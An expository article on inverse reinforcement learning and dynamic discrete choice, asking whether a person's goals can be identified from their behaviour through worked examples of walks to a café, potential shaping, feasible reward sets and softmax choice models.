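# Whether behaviour can identify a person's goal when many goals fit

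## What does it take to infer a goal from behaviour?

Inferring a goal from behaviour means working backwards from what someone does to what they want. People do this every day, and economists, psychologists and computer scientists have built formal methods for it. All these methods face the same difficulty, which is that the behaviour usually fits more than one goal.

Ana walks to the café on 88% of mornings and to the library on the other 12%. The café has coffee, and her friend Ben is always there. The library has neither. A neighbour who watches her might conclude, with equal reason, that she wants coffee, company, or some of each. Each explanation fits every morning he has seen, so another year of the same mornings would not help him choose between them.

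### States, rewards and policies

Stating the neighbour's problem formally requires a few terms. A *state* is a situation Ana can be in, such as standing at her front door. An *action* is something she can do there, such as walking to the café. Each action leads to a next state with some probability (the walk to the café nearly always ends at the café, but the road might be closed). The states, actions and probabilities make up the *environment*. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses the word in much this way, for a decision problem with the person's wants left out. Separating the two is useful because the neighbour can often see the environment but never what Ana wants.

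Ana's goal is represented formally by a *reward function*, which assigns each action in each state a number for how much she wants it. A reward function for wanting coffee favours the café because it serves coffee, while one for wanting company favours it because Ben is there. The two functions can give exactly the same numbers at Ana's front door. They differ only in situations the neighbour has not seen, such as when Ben is not at the café.

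Rewards can also come late. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. At 0.9, a coffee three steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73% of a coffee now. The *value* of an action is its own reward plus the discounted rewards that the person can expect afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the value of being in $s'$ and carrying on from there. A trip to the dentist, for example, has a low reward but a high value. Nothing Ana does today changes what she can do tomorrow, so the difference in value between her two walks equals the difference in reward.

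The last part is the *policy*, which gives the probability that Ana takes each action in each state. At the front door, she heads for the café 88% of the time and the library 12% of the time. Observing everything she does in one environment would reveal only her policy.

### From policy back to reward

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, normally starts from a known reward function and searches for a good policy. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that chess is an easy case, since everyone agrees that a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers the reward function from behaviour. Stuart Russell proposed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) first treated it formally in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

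Economists had worked on a similar problem for much longer. Revealed preference, the idea that choices show what the chooser prefers, is related to IRL. *Dynamic discrete choice*, a branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions, is closer still. John Rust set out its standard model in 1987, extending Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on one-off choices. Control theory has its own version, which Rawat and Rust trace to Rudolf Kalman in 1964. These traditions developed separately, but Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the econometricians' standard model and one of the most common IRL models are the same model described in different terms.

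Inferring a reward function from a policy requires an assumption about how wants turn into choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the *behavioural model*, and the inferred goal can depend heavily on it. Suppose Ana goes to the café 88% of the time and to the library otherwise. If we assume she always takes the action with the highest value, she must value the two equally, because otherwise she would never go to the worse one. The 88% would then reveal no preference, which is hard to believe of someone who picks the café about seven times as often.

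So work on real people mostly uses something looser. In the *noisy-choice model*, better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur, and the log-odds of choosing one action over another are proportional to the difference in value. With the constant of proportionality set to 1, Ana's mornings give

$$\ln \frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2,$$

so the café is worth 2 more to her than the library. Coffee could account for the whole 2, or Ben could, or each could be worth 1. Coffee at 3 and Ben at −1 fits as well (she puts up with him for the sake of the coffee).

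Models differ in how they explain the noise. Econometricians usually suppose that Ana does what is best every morning, given things the neighbour cannot see, such as a book she has to return that day. The matching IRL model instead gives her a small bonus for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust doubt that anyone cares how random their own policy is, which seems fair. But Kang shows that the two explanations cannot be distinguished using a record of states and actions, so the objection has to rest on what people are like rather than on the data.

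### Why the policy is not enough

The neighbour can already predict where Ana will be tomorrow without knowing what she wants. But if Ben moves to another city, the 88% figure alone is no guide to whether she will still go to the café, whereas someone who knew her goal could predict this. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the general point that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies. This is true of Ana's actual reward function, but not of every reward function that fits her mornings. Coffee and company both fit, for example, but they lead to different predictions about whether she will go to the café without Ben.

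Economists mostly want to predict behaviour under new conditions. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data could not show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish car buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. In these calculations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide. The buyers in the data had never faced taxes like these, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the inferred preferences are correct.

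Scientists may want the reward function for its own sake. Ng and Russell had models of human and animal learning in mind from the beginning. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for collective animal movement* (2022) applies the method to a captive population of guppies to recover the local rules behind their group movement. A reward function that predicts well but misdescribes the fish would not give the biologists what they wanted.

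Engineers try to infer goals from behaviour because they often cannot write down what they want a machine to do. For example, nobody knows the right reward function for scrambling an egg, but many people can demonstrate the task to a machine. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, describing how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route quality improved by 16 to 24%.

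How accurate an inferred goal must be depends on its use. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced probability distributions over reward functions to IRL in 2007, separate tasks where the aim is to learn the reward from those where a machine only has to learn to act like an expert. Skalse and Abate observe that, for imitation, it does not much matter whether the inferred preferences are the person's real ones, provided they help with the copying. A route planner that infers a preference for scenic roads, when drivers actually prefer empty ones, will still work well wherever the scenic roads are the empty ones. But a machine meant to help Ana by delivering coffee to her door must infer her real goal. If she goes out for Ben rather than the coffee, the delivery is worth nothing to her.

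### Estimation and identification

Sometimes the neighbour has not watched for long enough. If he has seen Ana at the café on 88 of 100 mornings, her true rate could easily lie anywhere between 82% and 94%. After 10,000 mornings, or about 27 years, the margin would be well under one percentage point either way. This is a problem of *estimation*, which he can solve by watching for longer.

The neighbour will never learn whether it is the coffee just by watching for longer, because coffee and company both imply the same 88% and so give any record, however long, the same probability. This is a failure of *identification*. In *A general theory of identification*, Basse and Bojinov (2020) give the definition that statisticians roughly agree on for models with parameters, which is that a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always produce different probability distributions for the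 data. Ana's taste for coffee is not identifiable in the environment the neighbour has watched.

If two reward functions generate the same policy, Kang notes, the data have the same distribution under both, so no algorithm working from those data alone can separate them. Ng and Russell had already found that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. It arose both when the observer knew the person's entire policy and in the more realistic case where the observer had a finite set of recorded paths.

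Ana's policy at the front door has one free number, the 88%, since the 12% follows from it, but her reward function has two, one for each walk. In general, with $|A|$ actions, a policy has $|A|-1$ free numbers in each state and a reward function has $|A|$, so observing the policy leaves one number undetermined in each state. That number has to come from an assumption, which cannot be checked against the data. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed number is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but the estimated rewards will be false.

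A goal that is not identifiable may still be *partially identifiable*, meaning that the data narrow it to a set of possible goals. Under the noisy-choice model, the neighbour has learned that coffee and company together are worth about 2 more to Ana than the library, but not how much each is worth separately.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some changes to a person's rewards don't change her behaviour. Adding 5 to the reward of everything Ana might do has no effect on what she does, because the policy depends only on differences between actions, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. If she always chooses the best action, doubling every reward changes nothing either. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars, and call such ambiguity superficial. For most purposes it is, but the units matter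 when comparing how much Ana and Ben crave coffee. However, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how people choose routes and activities, points out that adding a constant leaves behaviour unchanged only when the person cannot change how long the episode lasts. For example, someone who gets an extra 5 for every minute of a walk has a reason to take a longer route.

Other reward functions with the same policy cause more serious problems. If someone wants nothing, all actions are equally good for them and every policy is optimal, so an observer who assumes only that people choose the best action can never rule out that Ana does not care where she goes. *Potential shaping* changes the reward by adding the discounted "potential" of the next state and subtracting that of the present one. This also leaves the best actions unchanged, but it can make predictions wrong once the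 environment changes.

Ana's own case is different from all of these. Coffee and company are different goals, and they would send her to different places on a morning when Ben was at the library. The neighbour can't tell which one she has because no such morning has come along. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability and think it is the part of the problem worth working on, because an observer who can arrange the situations can overcome it. For example, a psychologist who wants to know what a mouse is after can rebuild the maze.

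The neighbour has also taken the behavioural model for granted. Suppose the library is open every day, but Ana relies on an old timetable that says it opens on only 24% of mornings. On those mornings she is indifferent and goes to each place half the time. On all the others she goes to the café. She therefore goes to the library on 12% of mornings and the café on 88%, exactly as the neighbour observed. He infers a gap of 2 in the café's favour when the true gap is zero. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* explains that when a model leaves something out, the inferred reward can reflect the person's beliefs or constraints. Habit could also produce the same record. Or Ana might firmly resolve to study each morning but give in when she smells the café, in which case it is unclear which place she wants more.

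Skalse and Abate distinguish ambiguity from *misspecification*, a difference between the assumed behavioural model and the way the person really chooses. They do not expect anyone to eliminate misspecification, since that would take a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour, which would also answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. Misspecification is also harder to notice than ambiguity, which leaves an observer with several answers and a reason to hesitate. A wrong behavioural model can lead to a single wrong answer, and more observations will only make that answer more precise without correcting it. Every result about what behaviour reveals therefore starts by assuming some behavioural model. Ng and Russell assumed the simplest one, that the person always chooses the best option.

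## Which goals fit the behaviour of someone who always chooses best?

Ben, a steadier walker than Ana, goes from home (A) through the market (B) to the café (G) every morning without stopping. In each place he can *advance* to the next one or *stay* where he is, and once he reaches the café he remains there. The neighbour knows this, has seen Ben advance every time from A and B, and assumes that he always takes the action with the highest value. Many reward functions fit these observations, and under this assumption the neighbour can work out exactly which ones.

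### Ng and Russell's condition

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a test that a reward function must pass. The test attaches rewards to states rather than to actions, so $R$ is a list with one number for each place, standing for how much Ben likes a moment spent there. An action $a_1$ is best in every state exactly when

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

for every other action $a$. Here $P_a$ is a table with a row for each state, and the row lists the chances that action $a$ leads from that state to each of the others. $I$ is the same kind of table for an action that never leads anywhere new.

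The formula is easiest to read from the right. The factor $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}$ equals $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$. For a person who keeps taking $a_1$, it adds up the probabilities of being in each state now, after one step, after two steps and so on, with later steps discounted more. Multiplying it by $R$ gives the value of starting in each state and always taking $a_1$. Multiplying that by the first factor, $P_{a_1} - P_a$, gives the average value of the states $a_1$ leads to minus the average value of the states $a$ leads to. If that difference is never negative, Ben cannot gain by departing from $a_1$ once. He cannot gain by departing more often either, because a plan with several departures can beat $a_1$ only if some single departure does.

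Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition directly from the definition of a best action. The reward of the present state is the same whatever Ben does there, so it cancels out of the comparison and only the value of the next state matters. When the best action differs from state to state, Amin and Singh replace $P_{a_1}$ with $P_\pi$, in which each row describes the action the person takes in that state, and leave the rest of the condition unchanged.

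For Ben, with a discount factor of 0.9, the middle factor is

$$(I - 0.9\,P_{\text{advance}})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 8.1 \\ 0 & 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row describes a morning that starts at home. Ben spends one moment at home, then one in the market (which counts for 0.9), and the rest of his time in the café, which counts for 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. Staying leads from each place back to itself, so comparing the two actions at home means subtracting the first row from the second, and comparing them in the market means subtracting the second from the third. The condition comes down to two inequalities:

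$$0.1\,r_B + 0.9\,r_G \ge r_A \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_G \ge r_B$$

(At the café both actions have the same result, so the third inequality is just 0 ≥ 0.)

The obvious explanation fits Ben's behaviour. If his rewards for home, market and café are (0, 0, 1), he wants to be in the café and does not care about the other two. Rewards of (−2, −1, 0) also fit, but in that case he has no interest in the café. He hates being at home and finds the market half as bad. With (0, −8, 1), he hates the market but crosses it to reach the café. If the market's reward were −10, he would stay at home.

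The neighbour can still conclude from the two inequalities that neither home nor the market can be worth more to Ben than the café. This holds whether he likes the café or merely dislikes it no more than the other two places.

### The feasible set

In their work on how much data inverse reinforcement learning needs, Alberto Metelli and colleagues call the collection of reward functions that fit the observed behaviour the *feasible set*.

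The feasible set always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, since setting $R = 0$ makes the left side of Ng and Russell's condition zero. Doubling $R$ doubles the left side, so every positive multiple of a fitting reward function fits too. An observer can exclude the zero function by requiring the observed action to be strictly better than the others, but rewards of (0, 0, 0.001) still fit, and Ben would be almost indifferent if he had those rewards.

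Amin and Singh point out that someone who wants nothing may behave exactly like someone who wants coffee, so a method guaranteed to detect indifference would have to report it for the coffee drinker too. They therefore require a method to be right only about people who want something, and accept any answer for people who don't. This seems to me the only sensible rule, though it means assuming that a person has a goal before inferring what it is.

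Because the condition consists of linear inequalities, any average of two fitting reward functions also fits. For example, (−1, −0.5, 0.5) is halfway between the rewards of the Ben who is drawn to the café and those of the Ben who flees his home. It describes a man with a little of both motives, whose mornings look the same. Amin and Singh also put an upper and a lower limit on each reward, which makes the feasible set a solid with flat faces (a convex polytope). Within those limits, the behaviour rules out some reward functions but does not distinguish between the rest.

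If the neighbour has seen only part of Ben's policy, more reward functions fit. Amin and Singh count a reward function as fitting a partial record when at least one complete policy agrees with the record and is best under that reward function. Suppose the neighbour works at the market and has never seen Ben at home. He can still infer that $r_G \ge r_B$, but not the other inequality, so for all he knows Ben prefers home to anywhere else and would never leave if he woke up there. More observation would remove only this part of the ambiguity.

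### Potential shaping

Some goals in the feasible set look nothing alike but give the same comparison between any two actions. This is easier to see if rewards attach to steps instead of places. Suppose Ben gets 1 for stepping from the market into the café and 0 for every other step, and the morning ends when he arrives there.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied changes to such rewards for a practical reason. Engineers often give a learning machine extra rewards along the way to guide it, a practice called reward shaping, and the extra rewards sometimes teach it the wrong thing. The safe kind of extra reward starts from a *potential* $\Phi$, which is any assignment of a number to each state. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then pays

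$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The proof that this leaves the best actions unchanged takes a few lines. Follow any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and add up the extra rewards, discounting each one:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each later potential is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so it cancels. After $n$ steps, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ remain, and the second term goes to zero as $n$ grows. Every path from $s_0$ therefore loses exactly $\Phi(s_0)$. So the value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, and their ranking doesn't change.

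If the market has a potential of 5 and home and the café stay at 0, advancing from home gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Advancing from the market gives 1 + 0 − 5 = −4, and staying there gives 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. The table compares these rewards with the original ones and with a third set, in which each state's potential equals its original value (0.9 at home, 1 in the market).

| Step | Original reward | Potential 5 at the market | Potential equal to value |
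|---|---|---|---|
| Home, advance | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Home, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Market, advance | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Market, stay | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

A potential of 5 at the market changes the individual rewards but not Ben's best choice. He now gets 4.5 for arriving at the market and −4 for going from there into the café, so someone reading the rewards one at a time would conclude that he loves the first step and dreads the second. The return from home is still 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9, as it was under the original rewards. From the market, going straight in is now worth −4 instead of 1, and waiting one step before going in is worth −4.1 instead of 0.9. Both have dropped by 5, so going straight in is still better by 0.1.

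The last column leaves out the café. This Ben gets no reward for arriving anywhere and is slightly annoyed whenever he stands still. He needs no foresight, because the best step is always the one with the highest immediate reward. His mornings look the same as those of a Ben who wants to reach the café, so someone who assumes only that Ben chooses best has no grounds for preferring either description.

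If the morning ends at the café, the leftover term doesn't shrink towards 0, so the café's potential has to be 0. This is why adding a constant to every reward is only sometimes harmless. Skalse and Abate show that adding a constant $c$ is itself potential shaping, with a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, but that potential is ruled out when the café's must be 0. If Ben gets an extra reward of 0.5 for every step he takes before the morning ends, waiting in the market forever is worth 5 and going straight into the café is worth only 1.5, so he would never arrive. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to extra rewards that, like this one, do not come from a potential.

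*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Any change to the reward other than potential shaping or positive rescaling may alter the best actions, unless one knows more about the environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* call this a partial converse because it relies on letting the environment vary freely. They also credit Porteus with related work in 1975 and say that the 1999 paper re-established part of what was known. The neighbour does know more about the environment, since he has watched Ben in one town with one set of streets. Many more changes to the reward leave the best actions unchanged there.

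### What the best actions do determine

Suppose we change Ben's reward so that he would lose 100, instead of nothing, by staying in the market for a step. He never stays there, so he still spends his mornings the same way. But no potential could produce this change in reward, because shaping preserves the gap between two actions' values, and the gap between leaving and staying has grown from 0.1 to 100.1.

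Skalse and Abate describe all the changes of this kind at once. An *optimality-preserving transformation* replaces a reward function $R_1$ with a new one, $R_2$, for which some assignment $\psi$ of numbers to states satisfies

$$R_2(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\psi(s') \le \psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when $a$ was a best action under $R_1$. (They let the reward depend on the next state too, and use its average here.)

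The definition also shows how to construct reward functions. First choose any value for each state, say 2 for home and −3 for the market, with the café at 0 because the morning ends there. Then give each best action the reward that makes the two sides equal. The reward for advancing from home must be 4.7, since 4.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 2, and the reward for advancing from the market must be −3. Finally, give every other action any reward that keeps its total below the state's value. The reward for staying can be anything below 0.2 at home and anything below −0.3 in the market. Ben walks to the café under every reward function built this way.

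The recipe works because the inequality amounts to the equation that defines the best achievable values, and that equation has only one solution. So $\psi$ must give the best achievable values under $R_2$, and the actions that reach equality must be the best actions. Conversely, any reward function with the same best actions passes the test if $\psi$ is set to that function's best achievable values. Skalse and Abate prove that the full set of best actions in every state determines the reward function up to optimality-preserving transformations, and no further.

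Ben has four rewards before he reaches the café, one for each action in each of two places. The recipe also has four free choices, two state values and two shortfalls, so his behaviour gives only inequalities between his rewards and no equations. An equation appears only when two actions tie for best, as Ana's two walks would, because neither action then has a shortfall. Skalse and Abate deliberately ignore how often a person picks each tied action, because assuming that people choose the best doesn't limit how they break ties.

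### When only some of the best actions show

The result above requires the observer to see every best action, but a person may take only one of them. Suppose Ben earns 0.1 for each step he stays in the market. Waiting one step and then going in is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, the same as going straight in, so both actions are best. But Ben may be in the habit of going straight in whenever he has no reason to wait. The neighbour then sees him go straight in every time, which is also what Ben would do if waiting earned him nothing or lost him 100.

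Skalse and Abate prove in general that if a person's way of breaking ties ever hides a best action, the behaviour no longer determines even which actions are best. Ng and Russell's condition was also designed for an observer who sees only some of the best actions, which is why the zero function always satisfies it. An observer who knew he was seeing every best action could rule out the zero function as soon as Ben avoided any action, because under that function all actions are equally good.

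A machine that copies Ben's steps gets to the café whichever reward function is true. A machine that infers a reward function and then chooses any action that is best under it might infer one where waiting is as good as going in, and leave Ben standing in the market with a penalty of 100 a step. If it inferred the zero function, it could do anything, because every action is equally good under that function.

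### The ranking of everything else

Even if we know every best action, we know little about how the other actions compare. Suppose two reward functions both give Ben 1 for stepping into the café, but one subtracts 1 for each step he stays at home and the other subtracts 1 for each step he stays in the market. Going straight to the café is the only best course under both. Now suppose a friend who plans Ben's morning can't manage that course and must leave him either at home or in the market for good. Measured from home, staying at home is worth −10 and waiting in the market is worth 0 under the first function, while under the second they are worth 0 and −9. The two functions rank the friend's options in opposite orders, and Ben's past behaviour doesn't show which order is right.

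Potential shaping cannot cause this kind of reversal, because it lowers the value of every policy from a given starting point by the same amount. Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, positive rescaling, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave its average unchanged. Optimality-preserving transformations include many more than these three. Except in an environment with a single state and two actions, some reward functions always share all their best actions but rank the rest differently.

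A café menu shows why the exception is so small. If the café serves only coffee and tea and Ben always orders coffee, then coffee comes first, tea comes second, and the ranking is complete. If the café adds juice and Ben still always orders coffee, we can't tell from his orders whether he prefers juice or tea. Skalse and Abate mention two cases in which the full ranking can still be determined. If coffee and tea are known to tie for best, juice must come last, and if all three are known to tie, there is nothing more to rank. They regard such cases as marginal and expect that reward functions with the same best actions will often rank the remaining policies very differently, though they do not calculate by how much.

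The neighbour has trouble identifying Ben's goal because Ben never orders the tea. Someone who sometimes chose worse options, and chose slightly worse ones more often than terrible ones, would reveal much more about their goal.

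## Does it help that people sometimes choose worse options?

Suppose that over a hundred mornings Ben orders coffee 80 times, tea 15 times and juice 5 times. An observer who assumes that he always chooses best can only conclude that he likes all three equally. An observer who uses the noisy-choice model can rank the drinks and calculate how much more Ben values one than another. Coffee is worth ln(80/15) ≈ 1.67 more to Ben than tea, and tea is worth ln(15/5) ≈ 1.10 more than juice.

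How often someone takes a worse action shows how much worse it is for them. When Ben always chose the best action, he behaved the same whether staying in the market was worse than leaving by 0.1 or by 100.1. If he chose noisily, he would stay in about 48% of his decisions at a gap of 0.1, 10% at a gap of 2.2, about 0.7% at a gap of 5, and roughly one in 22,000 at a gap of 10. At a gap of 100, he would stay too rarely for anyone to observe it in a lifetime. The model never makes a probability exactly zero, so even that gap is identifiable in principle, but in practice lapses are informative mostly about options that are not far worse than the best one.

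Lapses also lead people into situations they would otherwise avoid, where an observer can see what they do next. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a noisy chooser takes each available action some of the time. So if the chooser can get from any state to any other, a single long enough record will show the whole policy.

### Two explanations of the noise

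The noisy-choice model turns values into probabilities by the *softmax rule*:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\lambda)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the amount of noise. When $\lambda$ is close to 0, the person nearly always takes the best action, and when it is very large they choose almost at random. Dividing one action's probability by another's cancels the sum at the bottom, and taking logarithms leaves

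$$\ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)}{\lambda}$$

So the log-odds are proportional to the difference in value. An observer who doesn't know $\lambda$ can learn only the ratios between these differences, because doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The remaining calculations set $\lambda$ to 1.

Many other rules would also make better actions more likely. Economists explain the noise by unseen tastes, such as Ana's library book, and derive this rule from them. In Rust's model, Ana's reward for an action is $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where only she knows $\varepsilon(a)$, and she takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$.

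The model draws each $\varepsilon$ independently from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every action, the chance that action $i$'s total falls below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-(x-Q_i)})$. Action $k$ wins when its own total is $x$ and all the others fall below $x$. Adding up over every possible $x$, as Kang does in his proof, gives

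$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{Q_k - x} \exp\Big(-e^{-x} \sum_i e^{Q_i}\Big)\, dx = \frac{e^{Q_k}}{\sum_i e^{Q_i}}$$

which is the softmax rule.

In machine learning, Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the same rule in 2008 and 2010 from a different starting point. *Entropy*, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \ln \pi(a)$, measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is 0 for someone who always does the same thing and highest for someone who picks at random. Many policies can match the averages in a record of behaviour, such as how often a driver uses motorways. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues chose the matching policy with the highest entropy because it assumes the least beyond the data. In that argument, maximising entropy reflects the observer's caution, not what the driver wants.

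Other work adds the entropy $H(q)$ to the person's own objective, as a bonus for being unpredictable. At a single decision, the person then picks probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_a Q_a + H(q)$. At the maximum, $Q_a - \ln q_a - 1 - \eta = 0$ for every action, where $\eta$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So $q_a$ is proportional to $e^{Q_a}$, which is the softmax rule again.

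The noise also has the same value in both models. In Rust's model, Ana goes to the library only when something unseen draws her there, and the unseen taste is then worth −ln 0.12 ≈ 2.12 on average. On café mornings it is worth 0.13 on average. The average weighted by frequency is 0.88 × 0.13 + 0.12 × 2.12 ≈ 0.37, which is exactly the entropy of her policy. The bonus for unpredictability in the machine-learning model is therefore the average unseen taste in the economic one.

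In 2015, Matějka and McKay proposed another interpretation, in which entropy measures the effort of finding out which option is best. Someone who limits their attention to save effort will make mistakes that follow the softmax pattern. Rawat and Rust note that this account covers a single decision, and that extending it to sequences of decisions would require modelling how the person's beliefs change between them.

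Economists assume independent Gumbel tastes largely because they give convenient formulas, which normally distributed tastes would not. Independence is doubtful even for Ana, since a book that is overdue today will still be overdue tomorrow.

### Looking ahead

The values in the softmax rule include future rewards, so the person's future noise matters too. Before Ana learns her tastes for the morning, her prospects are worth

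$$V(s) = \ln \sum_{a} \exp(Q(s,a))$$

This is both the average of her best total in Rust's model and the highest value she can reach with the entropy bonus. If the library is worth 0 and the café 1.99, then $V$ is about 2.12. That is slightly more than the café alone, because on some mornings the library turns out better. Putting this $V$ into the usual definition of an action's value gives the *soft Bellman equation*:

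$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \ln \sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s',a'))$$

The equation for $Q$ has exactly one solution. Kang proves this by showing that putting any two guesses for $Q$ into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the guesses did, so repeating the step makes all guesses converge to the same $Q$. A reward function therefore implies a single policy, though several reward functions can imply the same one.

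Some models, including Ramachandran and Amir's, use the softmax rule but calculate the values as if the person will choose the best option at every later step. Skalse and Abate call this behavioural model Boltzmann-rational and distinguish it from the version with soft values, which they call maximum causal entropy.

The difference can be large. Suppose Ben gets a reward of 1 for stepping into the café and −0.5 for each wait in the market. If he expected to choose best afterwards, waiting would be worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, and he would go in 65% of the time. With soft values, waiting is worth about 1.04, since he might feel more like going in later or might enjoy the next wait. He then goes in only 49% of the time, although going in gives a higher reward and the only benefit of waiting comes from the noise. An observer who used the wrong version would infer the wrong rewards from either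 percentage.

### One missing number per state

A person's policy leaves one number per state undetermined even if they sometimes choose worse options. With four places and three actions in each, Ben's policy would give 8 equations for 12 unknown rewards, which is 4 too few. Treating his beliefs as unknown too would add 36 probabilities and no equations. Rawat and Rust, who count beliefs and the discount factor among the unknowns, write that there are "more equations than unknowns", but there are fewer.

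Cao and colleagues show that the missing numbers are the values of the states. Under the softmax rule, $\ln \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Writing out $Q$ and moving the reward to one side gives

$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

The theorem applies to any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability. For any choice of state values $v(s)$, the only reward function that has those values and leads to that policy is $r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$. Adding $\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$ to both sides leaves $\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$ on the right. Summing the exponential of this over the actions gives $e^{v(s)}$, because the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ satisfies the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution. Any two reward functions that fit the policy therefore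 differ by potential shaping, with a potential equal to the difference between their state values.

The easiest choice is to set $v$ to 0 everywhere. The formula then reduces to

$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

so the logarithm of the policy is itself a reward function that fits the policy perfectly. For Ana it assigns −0.13 to the café and −2.12 to the library. Someone with these rewards has nothing to look forward to, because every state is worth the same, and she wants each action precisely as much as her habits suggest. The neighbour could write down this "goal" without knowing where any of her walks lead, or how much she cares about the future. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that he has found what she wants. Cao and colleagues add that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted person of this kind.

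Skalse and Abate find one more source of ambiguity by letting the reward depend on an action's outcome. Two reward functions differ by *S′-redistribution* if every action has the same average reward under both:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, R_2(s,a,s')$$

Suppose Ana's walk gets her to the café nine times out of ten and otherwise ends at a closed road. If her reward is 1 for reaching the café and 0 for the closed road, the average is 0.9. The average is also 0.9 if her reward is 0 for the café and 9 for the closed road, so she would set out equally often in both cases. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward, because they don't affect the average. Changing rewards in these ways is called S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann-rational policy and the maximum-causal-entropy policy each determine the reward function only up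 to S′-redistribution and potential shaping.

This reveals more than the best actions do, because neither change affects how the person would rank all the possible policies. If Ben cannot walk to the café and a friend has to leave him either at home or in the market for good, his lapses show which he would prefer. Skalse and Abate say the remaining ambiguity is not a problem for someone who will use the rewards in the same environment, as long as the model of the person is right. It is still a problem for the neighbour, who wants to know whether Ana likes coffee.

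### Actions with known rewards

Picking out one reward function takes one more fact about each state. Economists often assume that in every state they know the reward for one action, called the *anchor*. Rawat and Rust trace the method to Hotz and Miller in 1993 and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. If $a_s$ is the anchor in state $s$, then

$$v(s) = r(s,a_s) - \ln \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_s)\, v(s')$$

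There are as many of these equations as states, and because $\gamma$ is less than 1, they have exactly one solution. Once the analyst has the state values, the earlier formula gives all the other rewards.

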